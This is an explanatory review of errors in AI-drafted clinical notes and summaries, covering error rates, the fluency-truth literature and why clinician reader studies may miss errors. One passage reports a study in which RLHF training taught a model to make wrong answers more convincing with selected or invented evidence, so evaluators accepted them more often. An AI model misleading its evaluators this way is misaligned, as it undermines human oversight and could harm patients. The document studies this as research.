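# Fluent AI-written clinical text and the errors that reviewing clinicians miss

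## The texts, the reviewers and the claim

Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, produce text by predicting which words are likely to follow the ones before. Since about 2023, hospitals and clinics have used them to draft medical notes, summaries and messages that doctors and nurses used to write from scratch. A clinician, meaning anyone professionally responsible for treating the patient, is supposed to read each draft before it goes into the record or to the patient. The drafts are tidy and grammatical even when a dose is wrong or an allergy is missing, and readers may be slower to doubt text that is easy to read. This concern combines several claims about texts and readers, some much better supported than others.

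### What the models write

A discharge summary documents a hospital stay, including test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up. Clinicians usually compile it by hand, searching an electronic record that is about 80% free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a paper on a project at a London hospital group. The main part of the summary is the hospital course, which narrates what happened between admission and discharge. Emergency departments write a shorter equivalent called the encounter summary. In each case, the model works from a written chart that a reviewer with enough time can also consult.

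An "ambient" scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a draft visit note. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports adoption of such tools at 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that used records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, in June 2025. The figure includes hospitals whose parent system was still installing the tools, so everyday use was probably lower.

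Models also draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Clinicians across the system that Washington University in St Louis shares with the hospital group BJC receive more than 5 million such messages a year, by WashU IT's count, and an Epic tool now suggests replies. Unlike a note, a reply gives advice, so it can match the chart perfectly and still be medically unsound.

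Doctors' reports suggest that these uses of AI are no longer niche. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of respondents used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. The share using it for chart summaries rose from 12% to 28%, and the share using it for draft replies to patients rose from 9% to 19%. In 2026, 28% used it for visit notes, charts or billing codes.

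### Rating and editing

Clinicians review this text in two quite different situations, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

In a reader study, clinicians rate the text. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital on five-point scales for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Each pair had one summary by a physician and one by a model, and the clinicians did not know which was which. A preference win is a comparison like this in which the model's text scores higher. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* reports a preference win in which blinded raters scored model-written one-line patient summaries above physicians' for accuracy, completeness and clinical utility.

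In practice, the treating clinician opens the draft, corrects it and signs. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians fixed names, drug doses and details of tests, and also did a lot of rearranging, such as breaking long paragraphs into bullet points or moving past surgery into its own field. Epic requires this review for its own charting tool, and the company and its customers monitor how many changes clinicians make, according to the trade outlet Healthcare Dive. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, calls the clinician the "final filter" here and warns that people do not always review machine output well or consistently.

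A rater has typically never met the patient and, unless the study supplies the chart and time to use it, can judge little beyond how the text reads. An editor was often in the room with the patient, but also knows that a machine wrote the draft and has other patients waiting. Either could be better at catching errors, depending on the type of error.

The amount of editing also doesn't show how well a doctor checked a note, since a doctor may leave a note unchanged because it is right or because they didn't read it closely. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who tried out an AI scribe in the summer of 2024. Among the 960 notes with usable data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as the software wrote them.

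### Three kinds of error

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 summarise emergency notes and asked resident doctors to mark the errors. The doctors' comments include a clear example of each kind of error.

An *inaccuracy* is a misstatement of a fact in the source record. One summary gave a patient's HINTS exam as positive when the note had it as negative. HINTS is a set of bedside eye-movement tests that helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem in a dizzy patient. To catch an inaccuracy, a reviewer has to check the record, but only in one place, and can tell where to look from the wrong sentence.

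A *fabrication*, which many studies call a hallucination, has no basis in the record. In one case, GPT-4 added follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology that were not in the patient's note. Checking a fabrication takes more work, because the reviewer has to search the whole record to be confident that nothing supports the statement.

An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact that is in the record but missing from the text. For example, one summary left out that staff had activated a "code stroke", the emergency call for a suspected stroke. The text gives reviewers no sign that the fact is missing. They may already know what should be there, because they treated the patient or because summaries of that type always include it. Otherwise, they must read the whole record and judge whether each item belonged in the text. A reviewer might notice a missing allergy section, but probably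 would not notice a missing code stroke in an otherwise sensible paragraph about dizziness.

Omissions are also harder to agree on. In the emergency study, two reviewers initially agreed 95.8% of the time about inaccuracies and 91.9% about omissions. Disagreement was much greater in *OmitEHR* (2026), a test of software that searches model-written hospital courses for missing facts. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions flagged by the software. At least one of them judged 141 clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71. Taylor and colleagues asked each doctor whether the draft left out something "you would have included", which is a reasonable question but lets each doctor apply their own standard.

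It is also not always clear what counts as fabrication. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) objects that studies with strict grounding criteria count ordinary clinical inference as hallucination. The objection is partly right, because some of the follow-up advice that GPT-4 invented was appropriate for the patient's diagnosis. But a clinical note also records what happened. If it lists warnings that nobody gave the patient, the next doctor will wrongly assume that the patient heard them, even if the warnings are sound.

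### How often readable drafts are wrong

Williams and colleagues drew 100 adult visits at random from about 202,000 at the University of California, San Francisco, all by patients who went home rather than being admitted. They had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo each summarize the clinician's note from every visit, and told the models to add nothing that was not in the note. Two residents then compared every summary with its note, section by section.

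The GPT-4 summaries were short and fairly easy to read. They condensed notes of around 800 words to a median of 235 words, at a tenth-grade level on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which is based on word and sentence length. Of the summaries, 10% contained an inaccuracy, 42% a fabrication and 47% an omission, and only 33% had no errors.

That last figure is too pessimistic a guide to real use. The most common fabrication, with 15 cases, occurred because the hospital had blanked out identifying details before the study and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. Ordinary charts have no such gaps. Other fabrications were stock advice about follow-up or when to come back. When Williams and colleagues excluded these types, 47% of the summaries had no errors. Most errors were also minor. One senior emergency physician scored their potential for harm from 0 to 7, and the mean was 0.57. Only three errors scored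 4 or more. Two were omissions, of the code stroke and of a measurement of pressure inside the eye. The third came from a filled-in blank, where the model attributed a migraine patient's symptoms to vertigo "likely due to a stroke".

Even after generous allowances, about half the summaries contained problems. The residents found these problems with the original note at hand and a list of sections to check, and most readers of a discharge summary won't have both.

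Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report numbers that look far more reassuring. Fifty doctors annotated 12,999 sentences in 450 visit notes, with two reviewers for each note and a senior clinician to settle disagreements. They labelled 191 sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations. They also found that the notes left out 1,712 clinically relevant sentences, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts.

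Much of the contrast with the emergency study comes from the units. The notes were about 29 sentences long, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences means roughly one hallucination for every two or three notes. Omissions came to nearly four sentences per note. The 3.45% omission rate is also a share of all transcript sentences, including any small talk, which no note should keep.

Severity matters more than either rate. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. By that definition, 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (16.7%) were major. They conclude that hallucinations are more dangerous, which is right per error. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, and omissions are the hardest errors for a reviewer to see on the page.

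Some caution about this study is in order because all its authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product drafts clinical notes, and most of the consultations were mock ones. Of the 191 sentences counted as hallucinations, only 82 were fabrications in the narrow sense, while 56 wrongly negated something, which would often count as an inaccuracy under the definitions above. The totals also pool 18 set-ups, one of which consisted of notes by human clinicians, and results varied greatly between them. A version in which the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, against 4 for a version without that step. One of the best versions had 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. A single error rate for "GPT-4" is therefore not very informative without details of the prompt and workflow.

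Both studies used June 2023 versions of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613 and the longer-input GPT-4-32k-0613), which newer models have long superseded, so the percentages should not be read as current. The pattern of improvement may stay relevant longer. In the emergency study, the share of summaries with an inaccuracy fell from 36% with GPT-3.5-turbo to 10% with GPT-4, and the share with a fabrication fell from 64% to 42%. The share with an omission barely changed, from 50% to 47%.

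Later evidence is consistent with that. The doctors in the Davis pilot assessed 356 of their own scribe drafts and reported omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and an error with potentially serious consequences in 5.3%. One draft told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. These rates are lower than GPT-4's, but the doctors compared the drafts with their memory of the visit rather than a transcript, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey. In the *OmitEHR* test, both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of 25 model-written hospital courses. Software had pointed them to the possible omissions, so the result shows that the texts were incomplete but not whether an unaided reader would notice.

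### The claim in five premises

Besides the fact that drafts contain errors, the conclusion that good prose makes those errors dangerous requires something like the following.

1. **Model text is fluent whether or not it is correct.** *For the record*, a review of voice-based documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* both state this, without measuring it. The premise would fail if wrong passages tended to read worse, or contradicted their surroundings. Williams and colleagues did not compare the readability of faulty and clean summaries. They did find that GPT-4 wrote at a slightly easier grade level than GPT-3.5-turbo and made fewer errors, so between those two models the more readable text was also the better one.
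2. **Readers take fluency as a sign of accuracy.** Clinicians might not. They read hurried, badly written notes by excellent colleagues every day, and may have learned to ignore polish.
3. **Clinicians therefore notice fewer errors.** A reader could find a smooth text more believable and still check the doses. Clinicians could also miss errors for reasons that have nothing to do with style, such as a lack of time, or automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking.
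4. **The errors survive into records and advice.** Raters in a study may miss what the treating doctor, who remembers the visit, would correct before signing.
5. **Preference wins therefore overstate safety.** This fails if the clinicians' own texts are no better. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier count of one error and four omissions in the average note written by a person, and in their own comparison clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's, though fewer omissions.

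The "therefore" in the last premise is weaker than it appears. Even if fluency had no effect on clinicians, raters who never open the chart would still miss a fabricated appointment, and their scores would still provide little evidence about safety. Fluency could also mislead every rater in every study without making the notes that doctors sign in practice any less accurate.

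## Fluency as a sign of accuracy

Psychologists tested whether easily read sentences seem truer long before today's language models existed. Other researchers have since tested related ideas on AI-written text, a few of them in experiments with physicians.

### What makes a text look reliable

Suppose a junior doctor writes "pt home on apixaban 5 bd, ?restart aspirin, GP r/v". A model might turn this into "The patient went home on apixaban 5 mg twice daily and should restart aspirin after GP review." The new version is more fluent because it is grammatical and readers don't have to decode the shorthand. It is also longer, and if the software files it under a "Medications" heading, the layout has changed too. Layout affects how easily a text reads, but headings and bullet points can change while the sentences stay the same, so it helps to consider layout separately.

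The model also removed the question mark, which makes its version more assertive. The doctor had not decided about the aspirin, so this apparent tidying-up made the text inaccurate.

If doctors who read the model's version miss more errors than doctors who read the original, any of the four changes, or a combination, could be responsible. Finding no difference would also be hard to interpret, because the confident wording might make readers less suspicious while the heading helps them find the drug list faster, and the two effects could cancel out. Most comparisons of model-written and doctor-written text have this problem, including the one in which eight clinicians scored Dutch discharge summaries. Those summaries also differed in which facts they contained. Separating the effects requires a factorial experiment that varies each feature independently and keeps the facts the same.

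Length and assertiveness seem to influence readers in their own right. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Steyvers and colleagues, also from 2025, in which people trusted an AI's answer more when it included phrases such as "I am sure". They also trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate.

### Ease and truth

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "processing fluency". In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list sources of fluency that have no bearing on whether a statement is true, including the contrast between print and background, the legibility of handwriting, the font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

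People still have some reason to pay attention to ease. Schwarz (2018) points out that familiar material is easier to process, so the feeling of ease can replace more demanding analysis, for example when someone is judging whether they have seen something before or how common it is. Ease also affects judgements of other qualities, and the title of a review by Song and Schwarz (2010), *If it's easy to read, it's easy to do, pretty, good, and true*, gives an idea of the range. If clinicians respond to ease in the same way, a fluent summary could score higher on usefulness and completeness as well as on accuracy.

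In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement that is easier to read. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background, and asked whether each one was true. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones true more often. Since only the colour varied, ease of reading must have made the difference.

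Few people know where Osorno is, and the participants could not look it up. A feeling of ease probably matters most in such cases, because the reader has little else to judge by. Unlike the treating doctor, a rater who scores a discharge summary without the chart is in a similar position for many of its statements.

Applying the result to clinical notes also requires assuming that clear prose has the same effect as legible print. Notes in the same electronic record usually appear in the same font, whoever or whatever wrote them, so their differences in fluency come from grammar and order. The assumption is reasonable because Schwarz counts a message whose logic is easy to follow as another source of ease.

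### The Moses illusion

Readers can also miss an error even when they know the right answer. When researchers ask "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people reply "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Moses is also a biblical figure, so the wrong name is easy to miss. A clinician could similarly miss an error in a summary that lists metoprolol for a patient they know takes bisoprolol. Both are beta blockers, so either would look normal in the sentence.

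Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested whether people are more likely to notice that a question is misleading when it is printed in a hard-to-read font. In two experiments, more people noticed and fewer gave the wrong answer when the font was difficult to read than when it was easy. But people reading the difficult font were also less likely to answer correctly when the question was not misleading.

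So the awkward print made readers more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. They relied less on the first answer that came to mind, which helped when that answer was wrong and hurt when it was right. This matters for studies of error detection because reviewers can raise their detection rate just by doubting everything. A doctor who did this with AI drafts would catch more wrong doses but also change some correct ones.

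The broader theory that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully has not held up well. In the best-known experiment, people did better on trick maths problems in a hard-to-read font. Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled it with 16 replication attempts and found no effect on how many problems people solved. This does not directly refute Song and Schwarz, because solving a maths problem is a different task from noticing a wrong name. It does make two small-scale demonstrations with fonts weak grounds for expecting clumsy notes to keep doctors alert.

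### Confident text and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident a model's text sounded by putting a short instruction, hidden from readers, before each request. One instruction told the model to respond persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain. Five models, all now outdated, wrote news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Online crowd workers then marked the kinds of error in each text.

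A model might really make more mistakes when told to sound confident, so the three researchers themselves checked a subset of the texts, 300 for each type of error. The table compares the share of texts that the crowd workers and the researchers each marked as having an error, excluding texts in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: researchers |
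|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

An inconsistency here is a misstatement of something in the request. The requests for news summaries contained the article, so an inconsistency in those summaries is the closest counterpart to an inaccuracy in a summary of a patient's chart.

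Crowd workers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did in every row, and the gap widened as the text became more assertive. For factual errors, the crowd workers' count was more than half of the researchers' with cautious text, about a fifth with no instruction, and less than a tenth with assertive text. These ratios are not quite detection rates, because the crowd workers may have marked different texts than the researchers did.

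There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the exact figures. If the researchers spread their 300 examples evenly over the five instructions they tried, they checked about 60 texts for each, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three texts. They were also checking these texts to test their own hypothesis. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, so the experiment did not fully separate assertiveness from length. The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at 60p per pair of texts and a median of over £13 an hour, they must typically have spent less than three minutes on a pair.

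Assertiveness may have worked partly because readers were in a hurry, and a confident tone could persuade them that there was nothing to look up. A clinician signing notes between patients also has to choose whether to look things up.

Assertiveness differs from fluency, though, and this experiment did not vary grammar. Grammatical errors were so rare that Hosking and colleagues dropped the category from this part of the study. They came closer to testing ease of reading when they told the models to use either short words or technical language. The crowd marked factual errors at similar rates in the simple texts (5.1%) and the complex ones (4.4%), while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The crowd missed many errors in both, and simple wording widened the gap between the crowd and the researchers much less than a confident tone did.

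In another check, they showed workers some texts that the model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, yet workers marked more factual errors in them. This shows that a general impression can distort an error count. The reverse could happen with a well-written clinical summary, where reviewers who like the text overall could find fewer errors in it.

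### Training on human approval

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, a separate model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters reward answers that merely look right, this training can push the chatbot towards giving them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this with a small model that answered questions about long passages. For each question, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork then had three minutes and the full passage to decide which answer was correct, and they earned more when they were right. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students.

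Training hardly changed how often the model picked the correct answer, but it made the wrong answers much more convincing. With training on ratings collected for this task, evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. After the task-specific training, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of all questions, which is worse than random guessing.

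The evaluators' comments give some idea of why. The trained model's arguments cited selected or invented evidence and were internally consistent, so they seemed sound unless the reader checked the passage. In a parallel test with computer programs, training made the model's code less readable, but students accepted incorrect programs 18.3 percentage points more often, so ease of reading was not what misled them.

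The set-up resembles the situation of a doctor who has the chart open but little time to read it, and the study is a warning to any company that might train a note-writing model on clinicians' approval. However, it is not evidence about clinicians, who would usually know something about the patient or the disease before reading.

### Readers who repair the text

In the earlier examples, readers accept a false statement, but a December 2025 study by Oliveira and colleagues describes readers who improve a flawed answer themselves. Three evaluators from the research team scored answers by four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. When an answer was fluent and well organised, the evaluators tended to fill its gaps, smooth over its contradictions and treat its guesses as reasonable elaboration.

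In the last round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist. One question was about changes in a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, based on other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators objected to the list.

Doctors routinely fill gaps in each other's notes by assumption, and are usually right to. If a summary mentions a rheumatology appointment without saying why, they naturally assume a colleague had a reason for it. A doctor who assumed the same about the rheumatology follow-up that GPT-4 invented in the emergency study would have had no cause to look further.

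The study usefully describes the process but is weak evidence about the cause. It had three participants and did not compare the fluent answers with clumsy versions of the same content. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators recognise fewer errors as fluency rises. This fits what they saw, but they did not measure it. Their evaluators also gave credit for length and number of references, and one marked down a complete answer for being too brief.

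### Lay people and physicians judging skin

For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues ran similar experiments on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The paper, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, is the most prominent evidence that physicians resist fluent explanations better than other people do.

The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged each image both with and without an AI classifier, which was right about ten of the images and wrong about two. Some people saw only the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

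The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, between judging alone and judging with the AI.

| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Plus heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Plus similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Plus written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The widely reported figures of 13% and 21% come from the bottom row. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his own department, Columbia DBMI, the study's lead author Orson Xu attributes them to the way a fluent explanation makes an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct". But lay people gained 8.6 points and lost 14.6 with no explanation, so about two thirds of each figure reflects the AI's verdict rather than the explanation. The written explanation added roughly five points to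 the gain and six or seven to the loss. The adjusted estimate of the extra loss is 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so the true effect could be very small.

Even that remainder isn't due to fluency alone. GPT-4V was asked to justify whatever the classifier had decided. For one harmless mole that the classifier had called melanoma, its explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match, which is a standard warning sign. That gives a lay reader a reason to change their mind, even in clumsy English. The study had no group that read the same reasons in worse prose, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

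Some evidence suggests that readers did not weigh the reasons very carefully. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and when the AI was right, lay people benefited more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. Zewe reports in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. That fits the idea that readers respond to how an explanation sounds, but vague explanations also contain fewer specifics that could look wrong.

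### Did the physicians resist?

The physicians had a harder task, typing up to three diagnoses for each photograph from dozens of possible skin conditions. The AI suggestions they saw were right about 79% of the time. With AI help, their accuracy on the first diagnosis rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Written explanations helped them less than the AI's suggestion alone, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

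This is less reassuring than it sounds because the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. The measure also misses cases where a bad explanation leads a physician to replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, since both score zero. Flat accuracy therefore shows that the AI's errors did little net harm on this task, but not that the physicians recognised them.

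Xu and colleagues say that the lay and physician experiments are not directly comparable. They make a fairer comparison with 320 medical students, who did the physicians' task and depended more on the AI than the physicians did, which suggests that experience helps. However, they classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right on a case where the AI was wrong. That includes anyone who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong unaided, so the label partly measures how little dermatology a person knows.

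Whether participants gave their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's also mattered. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first, the largest such increase for any format. A doctor reviewing an AI draft also starts from the AI's version, although after a clinic visit they will already have formed a view of the patient.

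Other physicians have done worse. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, a viewpoint article, cites a randomised multicentre study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. The study concerned bad predictions rather than good prose, but it makes it hard to believe that clinicians in general are immune to being misled by AI.

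### How much evidence isolates fluency in clinicians

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) come closer to varying the text itself in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their randomised experiment, 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases with scans. A control group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

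Radiologists with the step-by-step version were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group. Those with the list of five gained only 2.5 points, which could be chance. The list averaged 209 words and the step-by-step text 189, so length alone can't explain the benefit. A long, orderly and plausible argument appears to have made these specialists more accurate, although the worry about fluency predicts the opposite. Spitzer and colleagues think that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors.

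The step-by-step format may also have helped because its advice was more accurate. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases in that format, against 75% for the short answer and 65% for the first item on the list. Radiologists who followed the advice without thinking would therefore also have done best with the step-by-step version. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and of the radiologists' answers, the format's advantage over the control group shrank to 4.6 points.

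Neither the radiology nor the dermatology experiment gave clinicians the same facts in smooth and awkward prose and compared how many errors they caught. The experiments that varied only ease of reading tested ordinary readers on trivia and trick questions. So there is some evidence that fluency can sway people in general and rather better evidence that assertiveness can, but essentially no direct evidence on whether fluency alone sways clinicians.

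We can't fill that gap by assuming that clinical expertise protects readers of notes as Xu and colleagues think it protected their physicians. A physician can check a diagnosis against what they know about skin, but medical training doesn't tell them whether a particular patient has a rheumatology appointment next month. A senior consultant who has neither met the patient nor opened the chart knows about as little about that appointment as most people know about Osorno.

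## What raters notice and what they miss

To measure how often clinicians miss errors in a text, researchers need to know which errors it contains. Reader studies rarely start with a list of known errors. They usually ask clinicians to report the errors they find, so a low count can mean that the text has few errors or that the clinicians missed many.

### Errors present and errors reported

A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of the errors present in a text that the reviewer notices. Someone who marks three of the five errors in a summary has a detection rate of 60%. Leaving false alarms aside for the moment:

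errors reported = errors present × detection rate

A reader study counts only the errors that raters catch. Researchers who use that count to compare model-written with physician-written texts assume that raters catch the same share of errors in both. Anyone who thinks that fluent prose hides errors would dispute that assumption.

Suppose 100 model-written summaries contain 40 errors, of which raters notice 50%, and 100 physician-written summaries contain 30 errors, of which raters notice 80%. The raters will report 20 errors and miss 20 in the model's summaries, and report 24 and miss 6 in the physicians'. The model will look safer, although its summaries contain a third more errors.

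A smaller gap in detection rates can also reverse the ranking. If the model makes the same 40 errors and the physicians the same 30, and raters notice 80% of the physicians' errors, they count 24 errors for each when they notice 60% of the model's. At any lower rate, the model appears to make fewer errors than the physicians.

Fluency is only one possible cause of such a gap. Suppose raters notice 80% of inaccuracies but 20% of omissions, whoever wrote the text. If the model's 40 errors are 20 inaccuracies and 20 omissions, raters report 16 inaccuracies and 4 omissions, for a total of 20. If the physicians' 30 errors are all inaccuracies, raters report 24. The totals are the same as before, even though fluency has no effect on these raters. Real physicians also leave things out, so the example exaggerates, but it is a reason to count errors by type before attributing a low count to fluency.

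Raters also report errors that aren't there. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 surgeons rated ten model-written hospital courses of patients who had undergone coronary bypass surgery. The surgeons knew which text was the model's and saw it next to the physician's version. For correctness, they gave the model's text 17 scores of 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, and 18 scores of 2. Of these 35 low scores, 26 concerned what looked like mistakes in the postoperative day, the number of days since the operation.

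The researchers then checked the day counts against the patients' records and found mistakes in none of the ten model-written texts and in four of the ten physician notes. The surgeons most likely took the physician's note as the standard and marked the model's text down for differing from it. The people who did the checking had also built the system, but a day count is easy to verify. A rater who compares a text with another clinician's, without seeing the chart, may only be measuring how much the two differ.

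### Estimating the errors that nobody found

When two raters check the same texts independently, the overlap between the errors they find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. *Probabilities in Proofreading* (George Pólya, 1976) shows how to calculate this for misprints.

Suppose rater A finds 12 errors in a batch of summaries, rater B finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, so B seems to catch about half of the errors, which puts the total at about 20. The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 were missed by both raters. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the general formula. If the raters find *a* and *b* errors and share *c* of them, the total is roughly *ab/c*, and the number that both missed is roughly (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*.

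The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. That is doubtful for clinical text, because an error that looks plausible to one doctor will probably look plausible to another. Suppose the same batch also contains 20 errors so plausible that neither rater notices them. The raters still find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common, so the formula still gives 20 errors in all and 4 unseen, when there are actually 40 in all and 24 unseen.

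Less extreme blind spots also distort the result. Suppose the batch contains 20 obvious errors and 20 plausible ones, and each rater notices 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the plausible ones. On average, each rater finds 20 errors, and the two have between 13 and 14 of these in common. The formula then estimates about 29 errors in total, with 3 unseen, but the raters have missed about 14. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* reports a related calculation for a realistic case, in which the true number of remaining errors was 22 times the estimate that treated every error as equally easy to find.

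The estimate can also be too high. If one rater concentrates on drugs and the other on the history, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will overestimate how many remain. False alarms like the surgeons' have the same effect if each rater raises different ones. But if fluent text leads most readers to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low because it undercounts those errors.

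### What raters could check

In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence introduction to each of 99 patients, using notes from the patient's last hospital stay. In a blinded comparison, 21 emergency physicians rated these sentences against those written by the treating physicians, with one rater for each pair. The raters could check both sentences against the same notes the model had used. The model's sentences averaged 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the physicians' averaged 3.40, a wider gap than for completeness or usefulness.

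It is less clear whether the raters had time to use the packet. They worked in their own time, in a single sitting, and the researchers report neither a time limit nor how long anyone took. The notes for one patient averaged about 5,600 words, or more than 20 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute, and some raters had ten patients. Some raters certainly looked things up, since one objected that a patient was "not actually on oxygen" and another noticed that both sentences mentioned a blood clot in the brain that the final MRI scan had not confirmed. Others may have checked a few details or none, and there is no way to tell which from a score of 4.

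The packet also favoured the model. Treating physicians wrote partly from what they saw and heard at the bedside, which was not in the notes from an earlier stay, so a rater would see these true details as unsupported. The model wrote only from the packet, so it had few chances to lose marks this way. The researchers dropped 12 of the 111 completed comparisons because the two sentences gave different reasons for the visit, and they describe the model's remaining advantage as a likely upper bound. They also note that an earlier blinded comparison of discharge summaries at the same university found AI-written and physician-written text about equal overall.

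In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that raters mentioned, which an accuracy score does not do. Seven general practitioners invented 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations. GPT-4 and a clinician who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words. Three other clinicians rated both summaries with the full record available. They noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

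The raters called only one of these a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a patient's doctor raised the dose of a diabetes drug "due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor raised it because the patient was tolerating the drug well, and the blood test to show how well it controlled the diabetes had not yet been done. Worsening control is the usual reason for a higher dose, so a rater who had not opened the record would have had no reason to object.

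One fabrication in 70 summaries is very few for GPT-4, since Williams and colleagues found fabrications in 42% of its emergency summaries. Some of the difference comes from the task. Shemtob and colleagues asked for shorter summaries and used invented records, which had no blanked-out details for the model to fill in. The review methods also differed. The residents in the Williams study were searching for errors, whereas the general practitioners in the Shemtob study scored statements about quality and could mention a particular mistake in a comment box. Any small error they noticed but didn't write down went uncounted.

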